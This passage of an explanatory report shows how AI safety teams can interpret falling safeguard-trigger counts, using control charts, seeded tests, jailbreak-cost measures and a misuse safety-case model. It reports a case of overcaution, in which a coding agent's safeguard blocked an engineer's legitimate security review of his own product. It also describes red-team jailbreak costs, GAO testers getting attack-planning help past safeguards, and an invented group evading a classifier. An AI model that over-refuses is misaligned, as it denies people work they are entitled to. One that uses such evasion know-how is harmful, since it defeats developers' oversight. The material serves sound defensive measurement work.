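He also called time "a pretty rough metric". The team broke the older model with a public technique they already knew, so the 10 minutes involved hardly any searching. The time also depends heavily on the subject. Another model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful categories, because companies had concentrated their efforts on biology. A long time on biology therefore doesn't show that a model is hard to break on fraud. The time also measures only how long it takes to discover a technique. Once someone publishes it, the next attacker can copy it in minutes.

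The same team needed six hours for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, close to the seven hours from 2025. This doesn't show that progress has stopped, because the seven-hour figure is for biology and the six-hour one seems to be for hacking tips, judging by The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, measures effort in money. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its testers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques and ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models in July. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those models above $14,200. FAR.AI calls its standard a floor because the attacks use only known techniques. Better-equipped attackers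 may find a universal jailbreak for less than $14,200.

Because the tests were identical, they also suggest where blocked attackers could go. Someone with $1,000 to spend could probably break two of these four models. A fall in triggers on Fable 5 could easily be displacement, since an attacker who gives up on it can move to a model that costs less to break. On a model that costs $58 to break, evasion is a more likely cause of a fall, because attackers have little reason to leave.

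Outside testing also depends on developers' cooperation. Ross Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (September 2026) that the AI Security Institute would not get access to test the two companies' new models. If that continues, the institute's series will have a gap just as the models become more capable.

### What each method can estimate

Seeded tests, rescanning and often a second detector can miss a route that nobody at the developer has thought of. If all three give the same answer, they may all have missed it. Outsiders' reports and surveys are slow and imprecise, but they are a useful check on the other methods because they don't depend on the developer's ideas about misuse.

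| Method | False triggers (F) | Attempts (A) | Detection probability (d) | Harm elsewhere | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a sample of triggers | Good estimate | Lower bound | No | No | Every missed attempt |
| Seeded tests | No | Estimate, when combined with caught attempts | Good estimate for the kinds tested | No | Routes absent from the tests |
| Two independent detectors | No | Estimate | Estimate for each detector | No | Attempts invisible to both |
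| Rescanning stored traffic | No | Higher lower bound | Upper bound | No | Routes the newer classifier also misses |
| Outsiders' reports | No | No | Rough estimate | Sometimes, if they trace a group to another system | Misuse that leaves no public trace |
| Anonymous surveys | No | Rough estimate for common misuse | Very rough | Yes, if they ask about all systems | Rare misuse and people who won't answer |
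| Expert effort | No | No | Cost of finding a way past the safeguard | Shows which other systems are easier to break | How many attackers will pay that cost |

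## How should a safety team read and act on a trend?

Before a safety team looks for the cause of a fall in safeguard triggers, it should check that the fall is larger than the count's normal variation. Factories do this with a control chart, which plots each period's count along with the average and two limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the average. A point outside the limits suggests that something has changed.

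### Is there a trend at all?

The ordinary chart for counts uses the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a period if they happen independently and at a constant rate. Its standard deviation is the square root of the average. For an average of 3,300 triggers a month, the standard deviation is about 57, so limits set three standard deviations from the average are 3,128 and 3,472.

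SPC for Excel's *Poisson Process Capability* lists independence among the conditions for using the distribution. Blemishes on a plastic film may meet it, but triggers often don't, because one group can send thousands of requests. Suppose that 2,400 people set off a classifier once each every month, and organised campaigns add the rest:

| Month | Single triggers | Campaign triggers | Total | Position on an ordinary chart |
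|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2,400 | 900 | 3,300 | Inside the limits |
| February | 2,400 | 600 | 3,000 | Below |
| March | 2,400 | 1,200 | 3,600 | Above |
| April | 2,400 | 600 | 3,000 | Below |
| May | 2,400 | 1,500 | 3,900 | Above |
| June | 2,400 | 600 | 3,000 | Below |
| July | 2,400 | 0 | 2,400 | Below |

In July the last campaign ends and the count falls by 20 per cent, although only one of 2,401 actors has stopped. The chart signals a change in six months out of seven, so the team would soon learn to ignore it.

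Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion. Laney, in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, describes charts whose limits "hug" the average while the points are scattered widely around them. His correction, which *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* explains, widens the limits by a factor based on how much the count usually jumps from one period to the next:

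limits = average ± 3 × Poisson standard deviation × σ

σ = average jump, in Poisson standard deviations / 1.128

From January to June, the month-to-month jumps were 300, 600, 600, 900 and 900. They average 660, or 11.5 Poisson standard deviations, so σ is 10.2 and the limits become 1,545 and 5,055. July's 2,400 is well within those limits.

The correction can make a large difference in real data. In *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, several of the 41 hospitals compared looked unusual under the ordinary limits, but only two did after the correction.

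With wide limits, the team will also miss some real changes. In the example, the total could halve without crossing the lower limit. The team should therefore chart single triggers separately, since they come from different people and fit the Poisson assumption much better. Their limits are 2,253 and 2,547, so a 10 per cent fall would cross the lower limit immediately.

Software that watches the classifier's scores for shifts is of limited help. Leong tested such a monitor and found that it detects changes in the mix of scores, which may have nothing to do with accuracy. Its false alarms rose 5.4-fold on varied production traffic unless he recalibrated it.

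### Counting actors and campaigns

A few actors can dominate a count. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three AI developers, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them.

| Developer | Exchanges | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% |
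| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 21% |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% |

If MiniMax alone had stopped, the number of exchanges would have fallen by about four-fifths, while the drop from DeepSeek stopping would have been too small to notice in the total. Counting accounts wouldn't have solved the problem, because resellers replaced banned accounts with new ones, and one network ran more than 20,000 at once. Anthropic linked the accounts through evidence such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and internet addresses.

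Some monitoring tools now do part of this grouping. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) describes a system for business customers that looks for misuse spread over many requests and opens one case for the customer's security team to review. Counting these cases comes closer to the number of actors than counting blocked requests does.

The team should also express each count as a rate, such as actors per million requests, and separate severe misuse from minor misuse. Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation after answering, without blocking anything. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that on Fable 5 this monitoring finds 78 per cent of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. The overall rate can therefore change simply because the mix of severe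 and minor misuse has changed. Both detectors may miss the same conversations, but a monitor that never blocks gives attackers no feedback.

A safety team usually sees too few campaigns to chart a trend. A fall from three campaigns to two could easily be chance, so the team will learn more by following each group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) labels each group separately and uses the speed, scale and depth of its operations to judge how much AI helped it.

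### A table for reading the measures together

Once the team is confident the count has fallen, it can compare four kinds of evidence. The table gives the pattern to expect under each explanation.

| | Changed safeguard | Deterrence | Displacement | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger count | Jumps on the day of the change, often for harmless users too | Falls among real attempts, often gradually | Falls among real attempts, often after a rival system appears | Often a burst, then a fall, while the accounts stay busy |
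| Seeded detection | Level if only false triggers went, lower if the safeguard now misses more | Level | Level | Level on old tests, lower on fresh tests that use the new route |
| Outside reports | Level, or higher if the safeguard now misses more | Fall | Fall for this system, rise for others | Level or higher, and the safeguards had flagged fewer of them |
| Activity elsewhere | No change | Level or lower | Higher | No change |

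Deterrence and displacement differ mainly in the bottom row, which is the hardest to fill in. The outside reports row matters most for evasion. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that in covert tests in spring 2026, GAO investigators set off safeguards on Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT but still got usable attack-planning information from each in under 12 hours. The developers' logs would have contained many triggers from those tests. GAO agreed that it ran too few trials for statistical significance, so its result can't serve as a point in a trend.

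### Twelve months on one service

In this invented example, a service handles 10 million requests every month, and staff read every trigger to find the real attempts. "Actors" are the people or groups behind those attempts. Each month, the team runs the same 100 seeded tests plus 50 new ones. Outside reports appear under the month when the misuse happened, so the team could not complete that column until the following summer.

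| Month | Triggers per million requests | Actors per million requests | Old tests caught (of 100) | Fresh tests caught (of 50) | Outside reports (already flagged) | Actors also seen by other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 330 | 60 | 75 | 30 | 20 (14) | 2 |
| February | 300 | 59 | 77 | 31 | 21 (15) | 3 |
| March | 345 | 61 | 74 | 29 | 19 (13) | 2 |
| April | 230 | 60 | 75 | 30 | 20 (14) | 2 |
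| May | 225 | 59 | 76 | 31 | 21 (15) | 3 |
| June | 190 | 45 | 74 | 30 | 16 (11) | 2 |
| July | 175 | 40 | 76 | 29 | 13 (9) | 3 |
| August | 160 | 34 | 75 | 31 | 12 (8) | 2 |
| September | 140 | 26 | 75 | 30 | 9 (6) | 11 |
| October | 185 | 27 | 74 | 29 | 9 (6) | 10 |
| November | 125 | 22 | 75 | 13 | 12 (3) | 10 |
| December | 150 | 28 | 77 | 28 | 13 (9) | 10 |

Triggers fell by 9 per cent in February because a campaign ended. The number of actors hardly changed, so the fall needs no further explanation.

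On 1 April the developer switches to a retrained classifier, and triggers fall by a third overnight. The number of actors, the test results and the number of outside reports all stay level. The old classifier, still running in the background, triggers about as often as before, so the triggers that disappeared were false.

In June, the developer starts reporting serious offenders to the police and tells its users that it is doing so. The number of actors falls by about a third in two months. Deterrence is the best explanation because the classifier catches as many tests as before, outside reports fall in proportion, and other developers don't see more of the same people.

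In August the monthly number of actors drops again, from about 400 to 340, which would rarely happen by chance. Triggers fall too, but the tests, the outside reports and the number of actors seen elsewhere change by only one or two. More people may have heard about the police reports. Some may have been on holiday, or started running models on their own computers, where no developer would see them. They may also have found a route that neither set of tests covers. The difference between 13 and 12 outside reports is too small to tell these explanations apart, and September's figures don't help because something else happens that month. The team should record August as unexplained, leave the threshold alone and try a wider range of fresh tests.

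A competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards in September. The team loses another 80 actors, and the number that other developers recognise rises from 2 to 11. Some actors have clearly moved. The team still can't say whether total misuse rose, because it has traced only about nine of the 80. If the competitor catches a quarter of attempts, as in the earlier example, only about 27 actors would need to move there to cancel the gain.

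Triggers rise by a third in October. This looks like bad news at first, but the number of actors is steady and one group accounts for most of the increase. In November that group's triggers almost disappear while its accounts stay busy. The old tests show nothing wrong, but the number caught in fresh tests modelled on the group's October requests falls from 29 to 13, and the safeguards had flagged only 3 of 12 outside reports. The group has found a way past the safeguards, even though total triggers had fallen to their lowest point of the year. The reports alone would have been weak evidence, because they were few and late.

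The developer trains the classifier on the new route in December. Triggers rise by 20 per cent because the classifier is catching these attempts again, which is good news.

### Why a falling count is a weak reason to loosen a safeguard

The first column's 55 per cent fall in triggers over the year doesn't show that the classifier can be less strict. More than half of the fall came from April's retraining. Part of it came from fewer attempts, but the strict classifier may be why people stopped trying.

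The earlier example of the 30 per cent fall shows what happens if the manager is wrong. Suppose half the attackers really did give up, and the developer then loosens the threshold. The looser threshold halves the false triggers but lowers the detection probability from 0.75 to 0.6.

| Per quarter | False triggers | Attempts | Triggers | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 4,000 | 4,000 | 7,000 | 1,000 |
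| Looser threshold, attackers stay away | 2,000 | 4,000 | 4,400 | 1,600 |
| Looser threshold, attackers return | 2,000 | 8,000 | 6,800 | 3,200 |

In the bottom row, successful misuse has more than tripled, but the count has fallen slightly. Anyone who took the original fall as a reason to loosen the threshold would probably see the lower count as confirmation.

The two mistakes also differ in how easily the developer can correct them. If the developer keeps the threshold too strict, harmless users complain and it can relax the threshold at any time. If it loosens the threshold too much, the harm may not come to light for months, and tightening the threshold again doesn't undo that harm.

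But strict safeguards can also block legitimate work. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code to find security problems in his own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. To get an exemption, he would have had to wait several business days, show identification and give up any exemption from data retention. He points out that criminals need no approval, since they can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

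His objection is strongest where those models are nearly as good, because the safeguard then prevents little harm and still obstructs defenders. It is much weaker for abilities that only the safeguarded model has. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with such broad biology safeguards because it judged that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find anywhere else. It says the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months.

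Whether to loosen a threshold depends on how much harm one successful attack does. In the example, the looser threshold spares harmless users 2,000 blocks. If attackers stay away, it allows 600 extra successful attacks, so it is worthwhile only if each does less harm than about 3.3 needless blocks. If attackers return, it allows 2,200, so it is worthwhile only if each does less harm than about 0.9 needless blocks. The developer might accept either number of extra successes for something like students generating banned coursework, but neither is acceptable for weapons, whatever the trend.

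The better argument for loosening a safeguard is that it blocks many harmless requests and a narrower version still catches the dangerous ones. Anthropic used this argument for its August biology update but didn't publish the miss rate. A developer can begin with the least severe category and keep the old version running silently. It should decide in advance what would make it reverse the change, such as an increase in actors or a drop in the share of externally reported cases that it had already flagged.

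### A model of how far safeguards dissuade attackers

Such decisions need an estimate of how much harm a safeguard prevents. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might make this estimate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below some threshold. The paper's example is a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm.

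The developer first pays a red team to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long each tester takes to get past the safeguards. Constant bans would interrupt the search, so the developer only tells testers when they would have been banned and adds the time a real attacker would lose to a ban, which a second team measures separately.

Experts then estimate how many people a year would make a serious attempt, how long they would persist, and how likely they would be to succeed with and without the assistant. The added risk, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift, is

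uplift = attempts per year × harm per success × (chance of success with the assistant − chance without it)

Safeguards enter the formula as lost time. Suppose a novice would put 60 days into an attempt and could make use of two answers a day from an assistant with no safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes an extra day and a half per answer, each answer takes two days instead of half a day. After 60 days the novice has 30 answers, as many as an unprotected assistant would have given in 15 days, and the chance of success is the same as after 15 days. With invented chances of success and 100 attempts a year, the model gives:

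| Situation | Chance of success | Successes per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 1 | 0 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10% | 10 | 9 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 2% | 2 | 1 |
| Someone publishes a universal jailbreak | 10% | 10 | 9 |
| The same, and attempts double | 10% | 20 | 19 |

The developer updates its risk estimate throughout deployment. Testers keep looking for weaknesses and can search the internet or buy jailbreaks on the dark web, as real attackers would. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* also suggests paying bounties to outsiders who report jailbreaks. If the estimate is on course to cross the threshold, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared,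 so a month was enough.

That result depends on what the model assumes about attackers:

- They are novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks on an attempt.
- A fixed number of attempts happen each year, spread evenly and independent of one another.
- Attackers ask for the same things in the same order as they would without safeguards, only more slowly.
- A published jailbreak does not change how many people try, or when.

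Clymer and colleagues say that some of the model's assumptions are false, but that a developer can make them all conservative, so they overstate the risk. Assuming a fixed number of attempts overstates the risk if safeguards deter people from trying, but understates it if a jailbreak attracts new people. In the last row of the table, uplift is about twice what the model predicts, and the three months would probably shrink.

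A developer's safety team could use trigger data to test several of these assumptions. It can count the new actors who appear each week to check whether attempts are evenly spread, and look for people who suddenly start using the same wording to check whether attempts are independent. When a jailbreak appears online, the team can compare the number of new actors in the weeks before and after. It would have to rescan stored traffic to include the people for whom the jailbreak worked.

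The team can also use triggers to estimate how long attackers persist. If the model assumes that novices will spend 60 days, but 95% of actors stop within a week of their first block, the model may be overestimating the risk. The team would have to check that those actors hadn't switched accounts, moved to another system or got past the safeguards. Staff can also compare real attackers' requests with the red team's set. If attackers ask for things that the set leaves out, the time the red team needed doesn't apply to those requests.

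These tests work best for common misuse such as fraud. Serious attempts at large-scale harm are so rare that a year of triggers may include only a handful, or none that staff can identify with confidence. To apply the tests to these attempts, the developer would have to assume that the people behind them behave somewhat like fraudsters, which could easily be wrong. Clymer and colleagues call their own model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they don't claim it suits harms that need only a few answers or a few days. Such harms could happen before the trigger count changes.
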